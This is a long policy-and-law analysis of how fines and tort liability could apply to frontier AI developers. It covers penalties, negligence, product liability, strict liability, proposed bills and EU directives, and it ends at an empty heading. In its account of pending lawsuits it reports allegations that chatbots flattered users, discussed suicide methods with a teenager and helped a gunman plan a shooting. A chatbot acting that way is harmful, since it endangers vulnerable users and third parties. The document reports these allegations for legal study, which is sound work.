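Facebook received the largest penalty for a repeat breach in technology regulation. Its first case, over charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, ended in a settlement that the FTC finalised in 2012. Facebook paid no penalty then because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. However, the settlement placed Facebook under a 20-year order, and the FTC could seek penalties if Facebook violated it.

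In July 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, for example by letting apps collect data about users' friends while suggesting that users could prevent this. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue and 23 per cent of its profit. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter.

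The statutory maximum gave the negotiators almost no guidance, so they had to settle on a number by other means. The maximum was $42,530 per violation, and Facebook had estimated that the data of up to 87 million people reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Counting each person as one violation would give a maximum of $3.7 trillion.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that $5 billion was too little compared with what Facebook had gained. The deterrence formula supports his approach, because a penalty of 23 per cent of one year's profit could still be smaller than the profit from several years of violations. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had also failed to comply fully with the new order. Meta disputed this.

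For the hypothetical developer, 9 per cent of revenue would be $1.8 billion, three times the EU maximum. Article 101 has no higher ceiling for a developer that repeats a breach or ignores an earlier decision. In the US guidelines, previous misconduct adds at most 2 points, which makes little difference to a large company whose executives took part: the hypothetical developer's highest multiplier would rise only from 3.6 to 4. Both methods therefore treat a repeat breach as a modest aggravating factor, although it is strong evidence that the previous fine failed.

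SB 53 does not raise its maximum for repeat violations either. The California Attorney General could partly make up for this by settling a first case through a court order that requires specific safety measures. If the developer broke the order, the court could punish it for contempt, regardless of SB 53's limits. Facebook's experience suggests that such an order can matter more than a small first fine.

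### Legal limits on large fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted all of the money. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence, and that taking the full amount would fail that test. The money was lawful, the man was not a smuggler or money launderer, the highest fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000, and his offence had deprived the government only of information.

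A developer that filed a report late could use the same argument. It would be less convincing from a developer that skipped an evaluation, because the missing information could concern a risk to many lives. Even then, a $200 million fine for a breach that hurt nobody would be open to challenge. Under the deterrence formula, the low chance of detection justifies that sum, but under *Bajakajian* a court compares the fine with the gravity of the offence. A legislature could improve the state's chances by writing into the statute that these breaches are hard to detect and potentially catastrophic, and by setting a high maximum itself, because courts give some weight to a legislature's judgement of how serious an offence is.

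The Supreme Court applied the Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), but it has not settled whether the clause protects corporations. California courts already review whether corporate penalties are excessive. In a 2005 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, the California Supreme Court considered the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay.

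Those factors allow very large total penalties. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The constitutional limit is therefore unlikely to protect a developer from SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. It would matter more if a court counted thousands of violations, or if a future law allowed fines large enough to deter.

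In the European Union, fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Commission therefore cannot fine a developer more than the infringement justifies, but it has a legal reason to reject a fine that the developer could treat as a business expense. This lets officials count the developer's gain when setting the fine more easily than an American court that looks only at the gravity of the violation.

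Article 101 requires intent or negligence. The EU's Court of Justice has clarified what a similar requirement means for GDPR fines. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), about a German property company that had kept tenants' data for too long, the Court held that an authority cannot fine a company that was not at fault. The authority doesn't have to identify the employee responsible or show that managers knew. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it actually realised this. If the Court reads Article 101 in the same way, a developer could not escape a fine by claiming to have misunderstood a clear commitment, though it might if the wording was truly ambiguous.

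In *ILVA* (2025), a case about a Danish furniture chain that belonged to a larger group, the Court held that the maximum GDPR fine depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", meaning the economic unit to which the company belongs. Authorities must also consider that unit's economic capacity when they decide whether the actual fine is proportionate and dissuasive. According to the European Data Protection Board, a parent and its subsidiary usually form one unit if the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct in the market.

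This rule applies less clearly to frontier developers, because the GDPR's fining provisions refer to an undertaking, while Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover. Suppose a group with $300 billion in turnover owned the invented developer. The maximum fine would be $600 million if only the developer's own turnover counted, and $9 billion if the group's did. At 20 per cent of the maximum, where the Board's band for serious infringements begins, the starting fine would be $120 million or $1.8 billion, and only the larger fine would make skipping the evaluation unprofitable.

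## Negligence, product liability and strict liability for harm

Fines go to the state, so the hospital whose computers an attacker shut down would get nothing from even a $600 million fine. To recover its losses, the hospital would have to sue the developer under tort law, which covers harm that people and companies cause one another outside any contract. Judges developed most American tort law case by case, and it differs by state. Three standards could apply, and the hospital would have to prove different things under each.

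| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer foreseeably put others at risk, so it owed them reasonable care | The developer supplied a product | The developer carried on an activity that the law classes as abnormally dangerous |
| Fault or defect | The developer was careless | The design or the warnings were defective | Neither |
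| Causation | The carelessness caused the loss | The defect caused the loss | The danger that makes the activity abnormal caused the loss |
| Loss | Usually injury or property damage | Usually injury or property damage | Usually injury or property damage |

The last row could be a problem for the hospital because courts often refuse to compensate a purely financial loss, such as income from cancelled operations, if the accident injured nobody and damaged nothing physical. A patient injured by the shutdown would have a simpler claim.

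Claimants rarely rely on only one standard of liability. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in San Francisco, includes claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, so the claimant can lose on one and still win on another.

### Negligence and the cost of care

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer already owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger. Deciding how much care is reasonable is harder.

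The best-known test for negligence comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. Strictly, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, because few precautions remove a risk completely.

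For the hypothetical developer, *B* is the $40 million cost of waiting for the evaluation and *P* × *L* is the $100 million of expected harm, so it was negligent not to wait. But if the added chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, *P* × *L* is $10 million and the developer is not negligent under the formula. The threshold for negligence is one in 2,500, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

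Juries seldom do this calculation. They hear from experts and consider what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. Breaking a statutory safety rule can count against the developer in a similar way.

All of these approaches require the claimant to identify something the developer should have done differently. Anyone on the dock could see that the barge had no attendant, but a frontier developer decides in private which data to train on, which behaviour to reward, which tests to run and which results are good enough. The hospital would not know whether the developer had considered a stronger safeguard, what it would have cost, or whether a test had predicted the attack. A court can order the developer to hand over its records, but usually only after the claimant has alleged enough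 facts to avoid dismissal.

Even with the records, the claimant must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. This can be easier with AI than with most accidents, because experts can run the skipped evaluation later on the same model if the developer has kept that version. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could infer that they would have counted against it. This rule is sensible because without it a developer could improve its position in court by testing less or keeping worse records.

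Another obstacle for the hospital is that a criminal carried out the attack. Courts generally excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that developers will struggle to claim that misuse was unforeseeable, since many of them publicly warn about it. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Courts could do the same for AI developers.

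### Defective designs and missing warnings

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the *risk-utility* test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. Under the *consumer expectations* test, it is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

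The risk-utility test closely resembles the Hand formula, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues think it misleading to call product liability "strict". But the burden of proof can differ. In California, once a claimant shows that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. That rule would help claimants who lack access to a developer's internal information, and most of the largest developers have their headquarters in California.

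The complaint in *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) gives several examples of alternative designs for a chatbot. The plaintiff was wounded in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and she alleges that the gunman used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The complaint describes the chatbot's tendency to flatter users, its personality, its memory of past conversations and its system for alerting human reviewers as features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust. It also points out that OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model in 2025 for being too flattering.

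The withdrawal is good evidence that a less flattering design was possible, but much weaker evidence that such a design would have prevented the shooting. The claimant must prove both. OpenAI could also argue that some alternative designs would make the product worse for other users. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about firearms would be less useful to hunters and novelists.

A product can also be defective because its maker *failed to warn* about a risk it knew or should have known about. The claimant must show that an adequate warning would have made a difference. A clear warning about long, emotionally intense conversations might have led a parent to intervene. A warning would not have helped the hospital, which never used the model, and the attacker would have ignored it.

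### Is a model a product?

These tests apply only if a model is a product. As of 2024, the few courts that had considered the question for software had mostly said it was not a product unless it was part of a physical object (van der Merwe et al., 2024). Developers can argue that a chatbot provides a service, or that its answers are ideas, like the contents of a book. Claimants reply that a company designs the chatbot, distributes it to millions of people and controls how it behaves.

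*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

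That distinction is useful but difficult to apply. If a model encourages a user to harm himself, its words are the immediate cause of the harm, but the company's training helped to produce them. No jury or appeals court will resolve the question in Garcia's case. The defendants settled it in January 2026, along with four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

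In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames, among other things, his misuse of the product. That defence is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, and a company that trains its chatbot to recognise suicidal users evidently foresees that suicidal people will use it.

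Raine has no reported ruling on the merits. Many similar cases have followed, and a California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court named the proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. At the start of December 2026, families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

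Federal courts may answer the question sooner. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the ruling concerned the suit's overlap with state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suits over the Florida State University shooting raise the question directly. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of them, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI also argues that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information. The widow of one victim has replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield OpenAI's conduct.

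### Florida's suit against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. The suit's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, marketed the chatbot as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers.

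The deception claims may prove the most important, because the state can win them without showing that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. Eight more states sued in October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes unfounded claims of safety as the states' primary charge. These suits could produce large penalties without settling the main legal question in the injured families' cases.

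A federal judge returned Florida's case against OpenAI to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state's attorney general asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails. If a judge grants even part of the request, general law will have provided a stronger corrective remedy than the state statutes written for frontier AI, which rely on fines.

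### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would end the dispute over whether AI is a product by declaring AI systems to be products under federal law. A claimant could win by proving any one of the following, and that it caused harm:

- the developer took too little care over the design;
- the developer took too little care over warnings or instructions;
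- the system did not match an express promise the developer had made about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even in a foreseeable misuse.

The last ground is strict. A developer would be liable under it even if it had "exercised all possible care".

Several details of the bill would help the claimants in the cases above. It counts training, testing and auditing as part of a product's design, so skipping an evaluation could itself be careless design. It also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that it never designed a harmful ability that emerged in training. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident without proof of exactly what went wrong, which would partly solve the problem of hidden decisions. A court would also presume that a danger is not obvious to a user under 18, making a missing warning harder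 to excuse in a case like Raine.

The hospital would also benefit, because the bill's definition of harm covers financial injury as well as physical damage. The hospital and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. Developers could not use their terms and conditions to escape liability.

The bill's standard for strict liability is unclear. It defines defective design for negligence claims, generally requiring proof that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, but not for strict liability claims. If courts used the same definition for both, strict liability would add little, because claimants would still have to identify a safer design that the developer had failed to adopt. If courts used the consumer expectations test instead, developers would face much broader liability. Under either test, stronger state protections would remain in force.

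### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

People can be liable for harm from some activities even if they weren't careless and nothing was defective. This rule began with the House of Lords' 1868 decision in *Rylands v. Fletcher*. A mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and its water burst through disused shafts below and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owner hadn't known about the shafts, but the court held him liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. The rule applied only to what the court called a "non-natural" use of land.

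American courts applied similar reasoning to explosives. In *Sullivan v. Dunham* (1900), workers in New York blew up a tree, and part of the stump flew more than 400 feet and killed a woman on a public road. New York's highest court held that her family did not have to prove negligence. The woman had no way to protect herself, and the benefit went to the people who chose to blast.

The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, turned these cases into a test. Its second edition lists six factors, none of which is decisive on its own. Frontier AI satisfies some of them much better than others.

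| Factor | Application to frontier AI | Supports strict liability? |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Minor harm is common in widely used models, but nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe | Unclear |
| Any harm is likely to be great | A model that can help build a biological weapon could kill thousands, though most accidents would be far smaller | For the most capable models |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Developers cannot yet guarantee that an advanced model will behave safely | Yes |
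| The activity is uncommon | Few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them | For training, but not for use |
| The place is unsuitable | A model can do harm anywhere, so the location of its data centre says little | Rarely relevant |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Models have large benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work | Probably not |

The main factor separating strict liability from negligence is whether reasonable care could have prevented the harm. In a 1990 case, Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability for a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago because careful maintenance could have prevented it. By that reasoning, negligence law is enough to cover a developer that skips an evaluation. Strict liability would matter if a developer ran every reasonable test and its model still caused a disaster.

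Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities and usually don't apply it to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. A company that blasts with dynamite is strictly liable, but the company that made the dynamite usually isn't. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could be compared to the blaster, since it can monitor users and shut the model down. A developer that publishes the model's weights looks more like the dynamite maker. It might therefore escape strict liability by giving up control that safety requires it to keep.

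The *Restatement*'s third edition is more favourable to claimants. It drops the factor of value to the community and requires only that the activity pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. But a judge who had to classify all frontier AI development today would probably decline to call it abnormally dangerous. It is too uncertain whether the usual risk is "highly significant", and many judges would leave a decision with such large consequences for a major industry to a legislature.

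### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would have state legislatures declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Its findings repeat parts of the common-law test, including the claim that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. The bill has no legal effect until a state adopts it.

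A developer would be liable without fault for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose failure would have a debilitating effect on the state.

The developer could not defend itself by showing that it had followed industry practice or that its model had acted unexpectedly. Claimants would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model for five years. All the developers that contributed to a model would be jointly liable.

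SB 53 covers only single incidents, but the ARCH Act adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve months. If claimants could prove that one company's chatbots had caused 100 separate suicides in a year, they would meet the Act's threshold. The hospital could use the Act only if its shutdown had a debilitating effect on public health or safety in the state.

One drawback of a fixed threshold is that after an accident that kills 99 people, every family has to prove negligence or a defect, which none would have to do if one more person had died. If the victims died separately, their families might not know when they sued whether the total had reached 100. A legislature could avoid this by applying strict liability to dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous cyberattack, whatever the number of victims. But a threshold does keep strict liability from applying to ordinary errors,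 such as bad tax advice, for which negligence and product liability are better suited.

### Should liability be central to AI governance?

Van der Merwe and colleagues regard tort law as a supplement to regulation. They think it can fill gaps until good regulation exists and then reinforce it, because the prospect of paying damages makes breaking a rule more expensive. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should come first. Frontier developers don't have to pay for the risks they create for other people, and Weil argues that the direct remedy is to make them pay. A tax could do this for pollution, where the damage from each ton is fairly easy to estimate. Nobody can estimate the risk from each decision in an AI laboratory, but courts can often trace an injury to a particular system afterwards.

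Like Shavell, Weil treats developers' greater knowledge of their own models as a reason for liability. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because a judge doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. This is a strong argument, because the Hand formula is hard to apply to a skipped evaluation, but strict liability doesn't make causation any easier to prove.

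Van der Merwe and colleagues share Shavell's concerns about harm that nobody can trace and damages that a company can't pay, and they see further limits to tort law. Some harms, such as election interference, don't involve an injury that a court can compensate. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most settle before a judge has clarified the law. In Garcia, for example, an early ruling on product status took about seven months, and the parties settled before any higher court could review it.

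Weil answers the point about speed by asking legislatures to set the liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. For catastrophes whose damages no company could pay, he relies on his proposal to increase the damages for smaller accidents, and would also require developers to carry insurance. He accepts that the extra damages would not work if no smaller accident came first. He also accepts that no court would hold a developer liable for helping its competitors catch up, even though this puts pressure on everyone to be less careful.

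Since 2024, California, New York, Illinois and the EU have adopted the kind of rules that were missing when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote. Only such rules can penalize a breach that harmed nobody. But the hypothetical developer would pay California at most $1 million for skipping its evaluation, while a single death could cost it many times that in damages. Where a breach causes traceable harm, the threat of a lawsuit is therefore likely to influence an American developer far more than state penalties do.

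#### The effect on innovation

Opponents of strict liability worry that it would make developers abandon useful products, because a developer would pay for all the harm a model caused but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer $50 million, give patients and hospitals another $300 million in benefits that they don't pay for, and cause an expected $100 million in harm. Society would gain $250 million, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $50 million and would not release the model. Under negligence, a careful developer would owe nothing for the harm and would release it.

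Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits directly, through grants or prizes, instead of excusing the harm, which helps dangerous products as much as safe ones. Strict liability also rewards research into safety. If the developer could invent a new safeguard for $20 million that reduced the expected harm to $20 million, it would earn $10 million after paying for both, and society's gain would rise to $310 million. Under negligence, the developer has much less reason to do that research, because a court is unlikely to blame a company for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented.

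Experience with medical implants suggests the worry is still serious. Around 1990, after the maker of their faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients began suing DuPont, which had supplied the maker with a small amount of material. DuPont defeated most of the claims, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that patenting of implants fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices.

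A frontier model is also a general-purpose input that other companies build into their products. A developer that earned little from hospitals might stop serving them if one lawsuit could cost more than years of sales. But DuPont and its competitors withdrew while the rules were uncertain, even though the rules mostly favoured them in the end, so the cost of defending lawsuits was a large part of the problem. Legislatures therefore have a reason to settle by statute whether a model is a product, whichever standard they choose.

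## What breaking or following a safety rule does to a damages claim

A hospital that sues an AI developer after an attacker shuts down its computers has to show that the developer was careless. If the developer broke a safety law by leaving out a safeguard, the hospital could try to use that breach as proof. A developer that obeyed every rule would want its compliance to defeat the claim. American courts generally give a breach more weight than compliance, but some proposals for AI would make compliance a complete defence.

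### When a breach counts as negligence

In many US states, breaking a safety law can count as carelessness in itself, a doctrine called *negligence per se*. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy that was travelling at night without the lights New York law required, killing the driver. The state's highest court held that driving without lights was negligent and that the jury had no power to excuse it.

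The doctrine requires that the claimant be one of the people the law was meant to protect and have suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an English case from 1874, a shipowner had failed to provide the pens that the law required for animals on deck, and the sea washed a customer's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved the sheep, but Parliament's purpose in requiring them was to stop disease from spreading, so the customer could not rely on the breach.

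The three states with frontier AI laws apply the doctrine differently. California presumes negligence from a breach, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. New York treats the breach of a specific duty in a state statute as negligence, but the breach of a regulation only as evidence of it. Illinois treats the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, which a jury may accept or reject.

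The hospital would have trouble with the second requirement. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, and it covers cyberattacks only if they lack meaningful human oversight. The developer could argue that an attack by a human criminal on one hospital is not the kind of harm the legislature meant to prevent. The hospital could answer that the same safeguard stops large and small attacks. Victims of an epidemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen would have a much easier argument.

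The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", so a developer could compare its publishing and reporting duties to the sheep pens, arguing that the duties exist to inform the public and the state and protect any particular victim only incidentally. That argument is weaker for the duty to follow a safety framework, which exists to reduce the risk itself.

Even if the argument succeeded, the hospital would have proved only that the developer was careless. It would still have to show that the missing safeguard would have stopped the attack. California's presumption also applies only to injuries to people or property, so it would not help with purely financial losses.

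### What the AI safety laws say about private claims

Like the other state laws, California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), allows only the Attorney General to seek its penalty but leaves existing claims intact. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also states that nothing in it creates a private right of action "associated with violations".

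A developer in New York would argue that a claimant who uses a breach to prove negligence is enforcing the Act by another route. The claimant would reply that the right to sue for negligence already existed and the breach is only a way of proving the claim. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because the Act says only that it creates no new right. But courts have disagreed about similar wording in other statutes.

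California's unfair competition law may offer another way to sue. It allows people who lost money through an unlawful business practice to seek restitution or an injunction, often even if the law the company broke gives them no right to sue. A subscriber who paid for a model that the developer released in breach of its framework could try this. It would be of little use to the hospital because it does not provide damages.

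The FRONTIER Act, proposed on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), has no clause on private claims against developers. Its ban on new state duties would not cover generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability would survive. If the federal law displaced a duty under SB 53, a claimant could no longer rely on a breach of that duty, but might be able to rely on a breach of the similar federal duty.

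The bill would probably also let a state adopt strict liability for AI catastrophes, as the ARCH Act proposes, because the ban covers transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not compensation for harm. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A state's case for a civil penalty can also help private claimants. If a court rules after a trial that a developer broke its framework, the developer often can't dispute that finding when victims later sue. A $1 million penalty could then be a small part of what the developer pays. But the developer therefore has a strong reason to settle with the state without admitting anything, which leaves the victims to prove the breach themselves.

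### Can a developer's own framework set the standard of care?

Negligence per se developed for rules written by legislatures and regulators. SB 53 requires developers to follow rules they wrote themselves, so a court would have to decide whether those rules have the same force.

American courts generally admit a company's internal safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but do not treat them as conclusive. Otherwise, a company that held itself to a high standard would be easier to sue than one that promised nothing. SB 53 weakens this reasoning by requiring large developers to have a framework and follow it, but developers still choose how much to promise, so the problem remains.

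Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model and skips the test once. A second promises only "appropriate" testing and never uses outside experts. If each company's framework set its standard of care, the first would be negligent and the second would not, even though the second was less careful overall. Lawyers would soon advise every developer to make similarly vague promises.

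Courts can limit what a developer gains from a vaguely worded safety framework by asking what a reasonable developer would have done and treating all the published frameworks as evidence. If four of five leading companies use outside experts, their frameworks help a claimant show that the fifth should have done so too, even if its own framework is vague. If the whole industry promises too little, a court need not accept that as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them.

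A specific promise should still count against the company that made it. It shows that the company knew of the risk and thought the precaution practical, both of which claimants usually struggle to prove.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further by writing the link between safety rules and damages into legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took every care. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

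Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant has presented a plausible case and the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

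These rules deal with decisions hidden inside an AI company better than current American law does. But it is unclear whether they apply to a breach of the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. The presumption of a defect applies when the *product* fails to meet a mandatory product safety requirement, while Article 55 requires the *provider* to assess risks and report incidents. A developer could argue that a model may be safe even if an evaluation is missing. Inadequate cybersecurity would fit the presumption more easily, since it is a flaw in what the company supplied. Breaking the code of practice would not trigger the presumption, because the code is voluntary.

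The hospital could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. A patient injured because the hospital's computers failed could sue the developer, but the hospital would have to rely on national law. German law, for example, allows damages for the breach of a statute meant to protect the claimant, but a court would have to accept that the AI Act was such a statute for the hospital.

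Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If one is late, an injured person there generally can't invoke the directive against a company, although courts must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can. The delay may be long. France implemented the 1985 directive almost ten years after its deadline.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a developer's or user's breach of a duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output. This presumption would have helped claimants like the hospital, whom the Product Liability Directive does not help. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Claims based on fault therefore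 still depend on 27 national legal systems.

### What compliance is worth to a defendant

A law can give a company that followed the rules three levels of protection.

| Effect of compliance | What the claimant can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Argue that a reasonable company would have done more | The usual rule in US negligence law |
| Presumption of care or safety | Show that the rule was inadequate or that the company withheld information | Texas law on products that meet mandatory federal safety standards |
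| Immunity | Nothing, unless an exception applies | Michigan's law on federally approved drugs, from 1996 until its repeal took effect in 2024 |

The usual rule treats public standards as a minimum, since a regulator may know less than the company or may not have updated its rules. Suppose a developer has installed every safeguard the law requires, and its engineers find another that would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm. If compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, omitting the new safeguard would probably be negligent, so the developer has a reason to add it. If compliance gives full immunity, the developer can omit it and save $5 million, while other people bear the $20 million of expected harm.

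A presumption in favor of a company that followed the standard is a reasonable compromise where the standard is detailed and recent. It protects the company from a jury that judges a sensible decision in hindsight, but not from evidence that the company knew the standard was too weak.

#### Medical devices and drugs

Federal approval of a product can block state damages claims, an effect lawyers call *preemption*. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), after a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for devices, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements for devices. The Court held that a damages award for a poor design would be such a requirement, so the claims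 failed.

Despite that protection, a patient can sue if the manufacturer departed from what the FDA approved. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court also let claims proceed over a pacemaker that had reached the market through a quicker review, in which the FDA spent about 20 hours mainly checking whether the device resembled an existing one.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court allowed a musician's claim that the warning label on an anti-nausea drug was too weak, even though the FDA had approved the label. She had lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected the drug in a risky way. Congress had not expressly barred such claims for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the original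 label, so whether a patient could sue depended on which version the pharmacist had supplied.

A frontier developer's position today is more like Wyeth's than Medtronic's. No US regulator approves its model before release, none of the state laws blocks damages claims, and the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time.

Two proposals from June 2026 differ on whether this should change. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that under OpenAI's plan, a federal centre would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Only Anthropic's plan resembles premarket approval. Even under that plan, the case for barring damages claims would depend on how thoroughly the government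 had examined the particular danger that caused the harm.

### Illinois's proposed shield

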